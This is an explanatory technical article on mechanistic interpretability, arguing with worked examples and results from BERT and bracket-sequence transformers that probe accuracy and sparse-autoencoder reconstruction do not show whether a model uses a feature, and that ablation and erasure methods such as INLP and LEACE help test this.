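# Why probes and sparse dictionaries do not show what a feature does, and how ablation and close reading help

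## What probes and sparse dictionaries are trained to do, and what they leave out

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Most of the work concerns language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give a probability for every possible next token. An automatic training process sets the model's weights, often billions of them, without anyone designing its internal workings by hand. Researchers who want to know how the model works therefore have to examine, after training, the numbers it computes between input and output.

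Researchers usually start in one of two ways, both described in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025). They name a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, or they take the network apart and then work out what each part does. The standard tool for the first approach is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the concept from the network's internal numbers. The standard tool for the second is a sparse dictionary, which learns to rebuild those numbers from a large stock of recurring patterns. The most common kind of sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

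Probes and dictionaries both learn from the activations at one point in the network, not from anything that happens later. A probe can therefore detect a property with perfect accuracy even if the network never uses it. A dictionary can find a pattern that is easy to label but has no effect on the output, or has a different effect from the one the label suggests. To find out what a feature does, researchers have to change it and see how the rest of the computation changes.

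### Activations, features and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector of $D$ numbers, the activation $h$. The layers pass information through the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, describes the stream as a passive channel. Whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it. So it isn't surprising when activations contain information that the model doesn't use.

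A feature is a property that the activations carry, such as "this text is in French". The usual working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of these directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as

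$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where $x$ is the input, $\rho_j(x)$ is the strength of property $j$ in it and $w_j$ is the direction for that property. It has known exceptions. Mueller and colleagues cite features that some networks store in the length of a vector and not in its direction.

The directions need not align with single entries of $h$ (neurons). Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that few of them are active at once. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, where two independent features share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0). A positive value means that $f_1$ is on, a negative value means that $f_2$ is on, and the reading fails only when both are on, which happens with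 probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$ that is one input in ten thousand. But this readout needs a threshold at zero, and the best purely linear readout of $h$ explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

### The two training objectives

A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). In the part-of-speech example from *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024), a probe given the activations for "The cat meows for dinner" should return determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun.

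To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on $N$ inputs, records an activation $h_i$ for each, attaches a label $c_i$, and chooses weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that minimise the average error

$$L_{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(c_i - w\cdot h_i - b\right)^2 .$$

When the labels are categories, researchers usually train the probe with cross-entropy instead of squared error, but the setup is otherwise the same. They then test the probe on activations not used to fit it, and if it predicts the labels well, the property is decodable. Many researchers keep the probe linear because, as Davies and Khakzar explain, a flexible enough probe can learn the labelling task by itself, and its accuracy then reflects the probe more than the model. They also point out that much of this work relies on the strong assumption that a model represents a property if and only if a probe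 can consistently predict it.

An SAE needs no labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) counts it among the method's advantages that unlabelled activations are enough. The SAE computes $K$ numbers from the activation, with $K$ much larger than $D$, and rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat h = b_d + \sum_{j=1}^{K} z_j d_j .$$

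ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each of the $K$ units is a latent, with an activation value $z_j$ and a decoder direction $d_j$. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), a study that used SAEs to trace particular behaviours of language models, $K$ was 64 times $D$. Training minimises, on average over a large collection of activations,

$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lvert z_j\rvert .$$

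The squared error falls as the copy gets closer to the original. The second term grows with the total activation of the latents, so training drives most of them to zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. Other designs enforce sparsity in other ways. The language model stays frozen throughout (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026). People assign meanings to the latents only after training, often by looking at the inputs on which each one is most active.

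The losses used to train standard probes and sparse dictionaries don't include the model's output. The activations come from the layer under study, the labels come from the researcher, and everything else is a parameter of the probe or the dictionary. Replacing the weights of every later layer with random ones wouldn't change these activations, so training would produce the same probe and dictionary. End-to-end dictionaries are an exception because their loss includes a term for the model's output.

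Decodability is indirect evidence of use. A model's earlier and later layers learn together during training, so information that takes up a lot of room in the activations probably helps the model somehow. This makes a decodable property or an active latent a reasonable lead, but it doesn't show which outputs the feature affects, and some of the information in the activations may simply be left over from the input.

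Training a dictionary also doesn't establish that its directions are the right ones. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that reconstruction error alone cannot identify them, because mixing the latents in any invertible way and undoing the mixing in the decoder leaves the error unchanged. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these mixtures, but several different sparse decompositions can still reach similar values of the loss. A single latent might represent speech in one decomposition and a blend of speech and music in another.

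### How to measure what a feature does

The downstream effect of a feature is the change in some output measure when an experimenter alters the feature, holds everything before it fixed and lets the model recompute everything after it. The measure, $m$, is a single number that the experimenter picks. For the input "The keys to the cabinet", a natural choice is the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is". If the intervention replaces the activation $h$ with $h'$, the effect is

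$$\Delta m = m\big(x \mid do(h := h')\big) - m(x).$$

The $do$ notation comes from causal inference and marks a value that the experimenter sets. Mueller and colleagues call this difference the indirect effect and subtract in the opposite order. The subtraction here follows the order in *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), so a negative number means that the intervention lowered $m$.

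Ablation removes the feature. For a latent, this means subtracting its contribution, $h' = h - z_j d_j$, and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The rest includes the SAE's reconstruction error, which *Sparse Feature Circuits* keeps as a separate term. For a probe direction $v$ of length 1, ablation means projecting the direction out, $h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$. A new probe may still find the same property along another direction, in which case researchers repeat the step until no linear probe succeeds. For a neuron, researchers usually replace its value with zero or its average. Different replacement values can make different components look important. Zero is an arbitrary choice for a neuron that may rarely be near zero in normal operation. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) defends using zero for latents by arguing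 that a latent is nonzero only when it moves part of the activation away from its mean.

Exact ablation gets expensive. With a residual stream 512 numbers wide and $K = 64D$, a dictionary has 32,768 latents at each point where someone trains one, and every ablation needs another run of the model. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects first. Removing latent $j$ moves the activation by $-z_j d_j$, so to first order

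$$\Delta m_j \approx -z_j\,\big(\nabla_h m\cdot d_j\big).$$

This estimate is the slope of $m$ along the latent's direction times the distance that the ablation moves the activation. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for all latents at once. Estimating effects this way is called attribution, and Mueller and colleagues stress that the results are local approximations, which are technically not causal evidence and not always accurate. For example, suppose $m$ equals a latent's activation up to a ceiling of 1, and the latent's activation is currently 3. The slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but ablation takes $m$ from 1 to 0. Variants based on integrated gradients average the slope over the path from 3 to 0. Here the average is one third, and multiplying it by the change of $-3$ gives the correct effect, $-1$.

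Steering adds a direction $v$ with strength $\alpha$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$, whereas ablation removes a direction. If the behaviour changes steadily with $\alpha$, the experimenter can use $v$ to control it. Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the model represents the concept along $v$, since $v$ may mix several concepts or work through a route the model does not normally use.

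Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. The experimenter runs the model on "The key to the cabinet", saves an activation, and inserts it at the same place in the run on "The keys to the cabinet". If this makes "is" more likely relative to "are", later layers respond to something in that activation that differs between the two sentences.

These experiments can test either whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour or whether it is necessary. Take an output that equals 1 if either of two components is on. When both are on, switching one off changes nothing, so neither is necessary, although either would suffice. If the output requires both, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. Inserting a component's value into a run that lacks the behaviour tests sufficiency, and removing it from a run that shows the behaviour tests necessity. Joshi and colleagues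 endorse doing both, because a successful patch leaves open whether other routes would have produced the behaviour equally well. When an experimenter disables one attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between token positions) in a real network, other heads sometimes compensate, so a null result from ablation does not quite prove that the model was not using the component.

One prompt is also a poor sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that exact causal scores for single inputs vary so much that a component's effect behaves more like a random variable than a fixed property. Experimenters usually average over many prompts, but an average can conceal opposite effects. If a latent raises $m$ by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its mean effect is zero.

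### Two examples small enough to work by hand

Let a concept $c$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the activation have two entries. The first, $h_1 = c + \varepsilon$, is a noisy copy of the concept, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $c$ and has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second, $h_2 = c$, is an exact copy. The model's output is $y = 3h_1$.

A least-squares probe for $c$ with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ has expected error $(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2$, which reaches zero only at $w_1 = 0$, $w_2 = 1$. The trained probe therefore uses only $h_2$, and it is right every time. Yet setting $h_2$ to zero, steering along it or patching it has no effect on the output, which is still $3h_1$ on every input. Setting $h_1$ to zero makes the output zero everywhere. If the researcher had probed each entry separately, the probe on $h_1$ would have predicted the sign of $c$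 correctly about 84% of the time (if the noise is normally distributed), compared with 100% for $h_2$. Ranking the entries by accuracy would have put $h_2$ first, even though only $h_1$ affects the output.

Comparing the probe with the model's behaviour would not have revealed this. The correlation between $h_2$ and $y$ is about 0.71 because both depend on $c$. The model does, in a sense, use information about $c$, but it gets that information from $h_1$, where the probe has no weight.

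For the second example, which concerns dictionaries, let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be independent with mean zero and variances 0.04 and 9, and let the output be $y = 10h_1$. Suppose the dictionary has a single direction, and its coefficient can take either sign. (A latent in a real SAE cannot be negative, but allowing it here simplifies the arithmetic.) The direction that minimises squared error is $h_2$, because it has the most variance. It explains $9/9.04$, or 99.6%, of the total, yet removing it leaves $y$ unchanged. The output depends entirely on the 0.4% that the dictionary leaves out, so if the reconstruction replaces the activation in the model, $y$ is zero on every input.

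If the dictionary were trained only to reconstruct, a second direction would let it capture $h_1$, but the sparsity penalty discourages using that direction. With one direction for each entry and $\lambda = 1$, the best coefficient for an entry is zero whenever the entry's absolute value is below 0.5. If the values are normally distributed, the coefficient for $h_2$, whose standard deviation is 3, is nonzero on about 87% of inputs. The coefficient for $h_1$, whose standard deviation is 0.2, is nonzero on only about 1%, even though $h_1$ determines the output.

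Both cases are constructed to be extreme. They prove that a probe can have high accuracy, and a sparse dictionary low reconstruction error, even when the features they find have no effect. Finding out how often that happens requires experiments on trained models.

### Searching for a feature when nobody knows its effect

The training objectives leave out a feature's effect on the output, and adding it would require someone to choose which effect to measure. A researcher would choose to compare the probabilities of "are" and "is", for example, only if they already suspected that the feature had to do with grammatical number, and a latent with no influence on that measure may have a large influence on another. A generic measure, such as how far the whole next-token distribution moves, avoids the choice but gives only the size of the effect, not its kind. It would also rank highly any direction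 whose removal simply breaks the model.

Mueller and colleagues organise their survey around this kind of trade-off. They use the word mediator for any internal part through which an input influences an output, and sort methods by how they search for mediators. If the candidates form a finite list, such as all the neurons in a model, a researcher can intervene on each in turn without a theory of what any of them does, but still needs a measure of the output. There are infinitely many directions, so a researcher has to use some kind of optimisation to narrow them down.

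Distributed alignment search optimises directly for causal effect. The researcher starts with a hypothesis, written as a small causal graph, about the variables the model computes on the way to its answer, then collects pairs of inputs that differ in one of those variables and, ideally, in nothing else. The method learns an invertible linear transformation of the activation, swaps the part that is supposed to hold the variable from one input's run into the other's, transforms back, and runs the rest of the model. Training adjusts the transformation until the output changes as the graph predicts. Training a probe or an SAE involves no such intervention. But the method can only test a hypothesis that someone has already thought of, and a failure does not show where the hypothesis went wrong. The learned transformation may also pick up a concept that the model did not have.

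To train a probe, a researcher needs only a named concept and labels for it, not a theory of how the model uses the concept. According to the survey, probes produce many false positives, which are directions that correlate with the concept but through which the concept does not affect the output. Some researchers now follow up a probe by intervening on the direction it found.

Training a dictionary requires neither a concept nor a target behaviour. The main reason to use one is that it can turn up something nobody had thought to look for. The result is a long but finite list of candidates. Mueller and colleagues say explicitly that the selection is largely correlational, with no guarantee that the list is complete or that its entries match the concepts the model computes with. It is sensible to screen the list afterwards by ablation or attribution, but screening cannot recover what the dictionary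 left out. In the second example above, a researcher who ablated every latent in the one-direction dictionary would find no effect on $y$ and would have no candidate left to try. Screening also requires an output measure, so using a dictionary only postpones the question of what a latent might be doing.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three levels, each requiring stronger evidence than the one before. They illustrate the levels with refusal, in which a model declines a request.

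Evidence at the level of association shows whether certain activations occur together with refusal. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that influences both these activations and the refusal. The reconstruction error of an SAE and a written description that correctly predicts when a latent will be active also belong at this level.

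Interventions such as ablation, steering and patching show whether changing a model's activations changes how often it refuses, but only for the prompts and the kind of change that the experimenter tried. They do not establish that the component they change is the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect would persist under a new type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals).

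A counterfactual question concerns a particular case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt on which a jailbreak worked. A researcher can rerun that prompt with one activation altered, and Joshi and colleagues accept the result as an answer for that one forward pass. Applying that answer to other inputs requires a model of the mechanism that specifies what stays fixed and what varies, and interpretability studies seldom have one.

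Shi and colleagues use a finer scale with six steps. It distinguishes functional substitution, in which the network behaves as before when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation, from an account of the features that correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. The reconstruction can preserve the network's behaviour without reproducing its computation, so successful substitution does not by itself explain what any single latent does.

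Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and found that about half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than their methods supported. The count depends on how they mapped verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" onto the three levels. They call the mismatches potential because an author who writes that a layer encodes refusal may mean only that a probe can decode it.

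## Grammatical labels in BERT: the first tests of whether decodable information is used

In research on language models, the question of whether decodable information is used arose from work on grammar. Around 2015, researchers trained linear classifiers to predict part of speech, gender, tense and number from word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, recount that in 2016 three groups independently applied such classifiers to the intermediate layers of deep networks. Within three years these classifiers, called probes, were a standard tool for studying ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, and BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides. Probes recovered parts of speech and syntactic relations with high accuracy, and some papers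 took this as evidence about how the models did their tasks.

### How much of the accuracy belongs to the probe

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score reflected the model or only the probe's ability to learn the labels. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags and labelled every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever its context. To do well on this control task, a probe has to identify which word a vector belongs to and memorise that word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

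On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. When the task was to predict each word's syntactic head, the larger probe scored higher on the control labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%). Dropout, the usual way to restrain a flexible probe, did not reliably raise selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity on parts of speech to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

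The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. The probe also reached 96.3% on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, so it could score highly even when the layers had learned nothing about context.

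Later work found problems with the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it, which makes it a poor stand-in for a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the probe and the labels together, so that anything the probe memorises adds to the total. Control tasks are still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

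### Properties that the task never needed

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the information was in the activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network encodes properties that its training task doesn't require. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard set of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the answer. They made similar datasets in which every subject, or every direct object, was singular, and trained comparison networks on equally large samples of the ordinary data.

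They then froze the networks and trained probes on other sentences, in which the property varied. For a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, the tense probe scored 82.8% after training on past-tense sentences only and 82.9% after ordinary training. The corresponding scores were 78.8% and 79.5% for subject number, and 75.5% and 76.1% for object number, where chance was 50%. The researchers made sure that the words associated with each label did not appear in both the training and test data, so the probes could not have memorised them.

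Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same network from random embeddings and trained it on the full dataset, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But training only on past-tense examples still made little difference with random embeddings (63.1%, against 63.8% for the comparison network).

They also built an artificial task in which the answer depended only on whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random position in half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance.

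These were small recurrent and bag-of-words networks, not transformers. The results show that a network can encode a property that its training task did not require.

### Taking a property out of BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use directly. They ablated grammatical properties in BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Their removal method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

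1. Train a linear classifier, with one row of weights per label in a matrix $W$, to predict the property from the activations.
2. Replace each activation $h$ with $h' = (I - W^{+}W)\,h$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. Now $Wh' = 0$, so the classifier's weights pick up nothing.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project again. Stop when a new classifier comes within one point of the score for always guessing the commonest label.

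With a single row of length 1, the second step is the usual ablation of a probe direction.

Any large edit can hurt a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If that did as much damage, they concluded that they had no evidence the model used the label. Another control tested whether the original edit had damaged anything besides the label information. They attached a vector encoding the correct label to each edited activation, retrained the later layers, and checked whether word prediction recovered.

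The table gives their results for BERT's final layer when the word to be predicted was visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. All figures except the direction counts are percentages.

| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
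| Fine part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of decodable information whose removal did no measured harm. Probes beat guessing the most common label by about 25 points, yet word prediction improved slightly when INLP removed the boundaries. Removing coarse part of speech had the clearest effect, lowering word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with fewer than 5 for random removal. Accuracy recovered fully once the later layers were given the labels again.

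The evidence on dependency labels is much weaker, although Elazar and colleagues count them among the properties that matter for word prediction. BERT's activations have 768 entries, and INLP removed up to 738 directions. Deleting that many random directions was enough to lower accuracy to 12.3%, and restoring the labels raised it only to 73.8%. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the word hidden, they counted 820 removed directions, more than the space has. Removing that many random directions deletes the whole activation, and INLP and the random control both gave 4.67% accuracy, so the comparison can't show whether BERT uses dependency labels in that setting.

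Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction ($p = 0.87$). The printed coefficient, 8.5, is impossible, but the figures in the table give a rank correlation of about −0.09 between probe accuracy and the drop in word prediction. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy, but it beats guessing the most common label by only 7 points. Ranking the probes by their improvement over that guess gives a correlation of about 0.77 instead. With only six properties, the result depends so heavily on the choice of ranking that neither correlation is good evidence. The phrase boundaries are better evidence against inferring use from accuracy.

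Even there, the finding applies only to the final layer. With the word hidden, removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers reduced accuracy, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT might process them earlier. Coarse part of speech showed a different mismatch between probing and use. With the word visible, probes recovered it from every layer with more than 80% accuracy, but removing it did the most damage at layer 11 of 12.

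Looking at individual words showed that removing coarse part of speech led BERT to put content words where function words belonged, which the average drop in accuracy would not have revealed. With the word hidden, the removal cut accuracy from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. The researchers read the predictions and found "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". They then ran a tagger over BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. It labelled 200 of the predictions as nouns or verbs before the removal and 3,982 after.

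### When removal damages something else

Amnesic probing relies on the probe to find only the directions that encode the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that the probe may also use other features, even when those directions alone would give perfect accuracy. If another feature correlates with the property among the examples closest to the decision boundary, a probe that maximises its margin will put weight on that feature too.

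An example with two numbers shows how. Let an activation be $(g, t)$, where the sign of $g$ gives a person's gender and the sign of $t$ gives their profession, and let a profession classifier use only $t$. The data contain $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, plus all four combinations of $g = \pm 5$ and $t = \pm 1$. A gender probe that uses only $g$ classifies every point correctly, with the nearest points at distance 1 from its boundary. Using $g + t$ increases that distance to $\sqrt{2}$, so a maximum-margin probe uses $g + t$. INLP then projects out the direction $(1,1)$, which changes the second entry from $t$ to $(t-g)/2$. At $(5,1)$, this entry goes from 1 to −2. Its sign now depends only on $g$ at all four points with $g = \pm 5$, so the profession classifier, which did not use gender before the removal, now does and gets half of those points wrong.

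Kumar and colleagues checked this with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on sentence pairs and tweets. They trained classifiers on data in which the concept was constant, so it could not help predict the task label, and then applied INLP. On the sentence pairs, where the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never", accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and the task label were correlated in the data used for INLP. A researcher using amnesic probing would have taken this fall as evidence that the classifier used negation.

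Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic dataset with strong correlation, by the time accuracy began to drop, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before INLP started.

This criticism matters most when the concept correlates with other information that the model needs, so it doesn't overturn every result on BERT. Removing random directions would not reveal the loss of that other information. The control that restores the labels is a better check, since a correct part-of-speech tag can't replace unrelated information that INLP has deleted. But the tag carries information about the word, and retraining the later layers lets them use it in ways that the original model may not have.

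### An exact solution for linear information

INLP also removes more than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, which removes the linearly decodable information in one step. It relies on the fact that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same mean activation. For a convex loss, replacing each activation with its class mean cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If the class means are all equal, the predictor then gives the same output for every input, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

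Of all the affine maps that equalise the means, the method picks the one that changes the activations least in mean square:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,\big(x - \mathbb{E}[X]\big).$$

Here $W$, which earlier stood for the probe's weights, rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. $P$ projects onto the directions in which the rescaled activations covary with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the projected part of the activations and keeps the rest.

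Rerunning amnesic probing with this eraser gave different results for BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP, used to remove 18 coarse part-of-speech tags from a layer, cut the rank of the activations by 360 and still left the tags slightly decodable. The exact method cut the rank by 17. INLP affected word prediction most at layer 6, whereas exact erasure had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its greatest at layer 11. Much of the apparent importance of the middle layers therefore probably came from INLP removing more than the tags. The late peak agrees with what Elazar and colleagues had found with the word visible.

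*LEACE* also reports erasing part of speech at every layer of larger models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older eraser called SAL, which can also equalise the class means, raised the loss to 3.24, so the measured importance of part of speech depends considerably on the eraser used. In Pythia 12B, even *LEACE*'s exact method raised the loss to 3.20, above the 2.66 of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Losing grammatical information alone should not make a model worse than that baseline, so the erasure probably disrupted other computations too.

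The guarantee also doesn't stop every linear classifier from detecting the concept. Suppose one class always has the value 0, and the other has 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Both means are zero, so the condition holds, but a threshold at −0.5 sorts 87.5% of cases correctly if the classes are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that rankings can still be informative when the means are equal, and that nonlinear predictors may still recover an erased concept. Later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so finding no effect after linear erasure doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the concept.

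Exact erasure can also remove too much. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives a case in which the concept has as many coordinates as the activation and every part of the activation covaries with it, some only slightly. The only linear map that then meets the condition sets everything to zero. These limits extend to some uses of steering, because *MidSteer* (2026) proves that when activations have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations, steering to delete a concept is a special case of the same method.

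### Measuring how well a removal worked

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested the interventions themselves before drawing conclusions about the model. They measured completeness, which is how thoroughly an edit changes the property it targets, and selectivity (not the same quantity as Hewitt and Liang's), which is how little the edit changes other properties. They used validation probes for both measurements, trained on separate data in which the targeted and untargeted properties were independent.

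Their test case was subject-verb agreement in BERT. In "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", the targeted property is the number of "boy" and the untargeted one is the number of "keys". For removal, the validation probe should end up undecided, with equal probabilities for all $k$ values of the property. If $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the probe's prediction and that even split, completeness is

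$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta .$$

When the edit is meant to switch singular to plural, the target is a confident prediction of "plural", and completeness is $1 - \delta$. Selectivity falls from 1 as the probe's prediction for the untargeted property moves away from its value before the edit. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity.

At their most reliable settings in the final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, and RLACE, another linear removal method, scored 0.30 and 0.78. AlterRep, from *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation to the opposite side of their boundaries, and it scored 1.00 and 0.72. Three nonlinear methods, which follow the gradient of a probe, had high completeness (0.73 to 0.89) but selectivity of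 0.40 or less. Strengthening any of the edits eventually reduced selectivity. In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear methods were the most reliable, but no method was reliable throughout.

BERT originally predicted the right verb form in 98.6% of the test sentences. AlterRep made it predict the wrong one nearly every time under most settings, so the final prediction responds to the directions that the classifiers found. The two removal methods had less consistent effects, and an experimenter who tried only those methods could have underestimated how much BERT depends on these directions.

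The low completeness scores for removal don't establish that the subject's number survived. With two possible values, INLP's 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave about 83% probability, on average, to one of them. That confidence lowers the score whether or not the probe's prediction is correct. Canby and colleagues offer a related explanation. Swapping "boy" for "boys" produces an ordinary sentence, but no English sentence contains a noun with its number deleted, so the probe's training data includes nothing like the erased activation. The erased activation is also unfamiliar input for BERT's later layers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of losing the property from the effect of the unfamiliar input.

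*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. The four methods in its main comparison all alter a property instead of erasing it. The paper's own method reaches perfect completeness and is the most reliable on every grammatical test except one, where a gradient-based method preserves the untargeted property better.

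## Brackets and Othello: small models whose rules are known

Nobody can list the variables that a model has to compute for ordinary English, so it is hard to tell whether an ablation removed the right thing. Some researchers therefore train small transformers on artificial tasks with known rules. They can calculate the true value of every relevant variable at every position, train probes for it, and work out how the output should change after an intervention. Removing a decodable variable from a model trained on nested brackets had no measured effect, but changing one in a model trained on the board game Othello changed its predictions almost exactly as the rules required. Researchers had first probed for the Othello variable under a misleading label.

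### Brackets

A Dyck language consists of strings of balanced, properly nested brackets, such as `([{}])`. The depth is the number of brackets still open, which after each symbol in this string is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The top of the stack is the most recently opened bracket still open. After `([{}` it is `[`, so the only closing bracket allowed next is `]`.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. They also trained four models on harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types and depths of up to 18. They scored the models on closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening partners. The base models got 98.2% to 100% of these right, and the models trained on the harder versions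 got more than 99.8% right.

The probes for depth and distance read the residual stream after the second layer. Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. For the base model with 64-number activations, the depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. The paper's main text reports this figure next to the ablation results for the harder versions, but its appendix gives $R^2$ values of 0.71 to 0.89 for those versions, which imply correlations of at least 0.84. The distance probe did much worse, with a correlation of 0.35 and a larger squared error than always guessing the mean.

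Ablating the depth direction did not lower accuracy on the harder versions. Ablating a two-dimensional subspace from the distance probe did not lower it either, and ablating an eight-dimensional one lowered the base model's accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues intervened on attention to study the top of the stack. An attention head assigns a weight to each position it can read from, and the weights add up to 1. When the model had to predict a closing bracket, the head in the second layer put about 98% of its weight on the matching opening bracket. The researchers masked the edge between these two positions by setting its score to minus infinity before the head turned scores into weights, so that nothing passed along it. This lowered accuracy on the harder versions by 0.967 on average, whereas masking a random edge lowered it by 0.014. The remaining accuracy was between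 2% and 5%, roughly what a model would get by guessing among 20 to 40 bracket types. The random edge is a weak control, though, because most edges already carry almost no weight.

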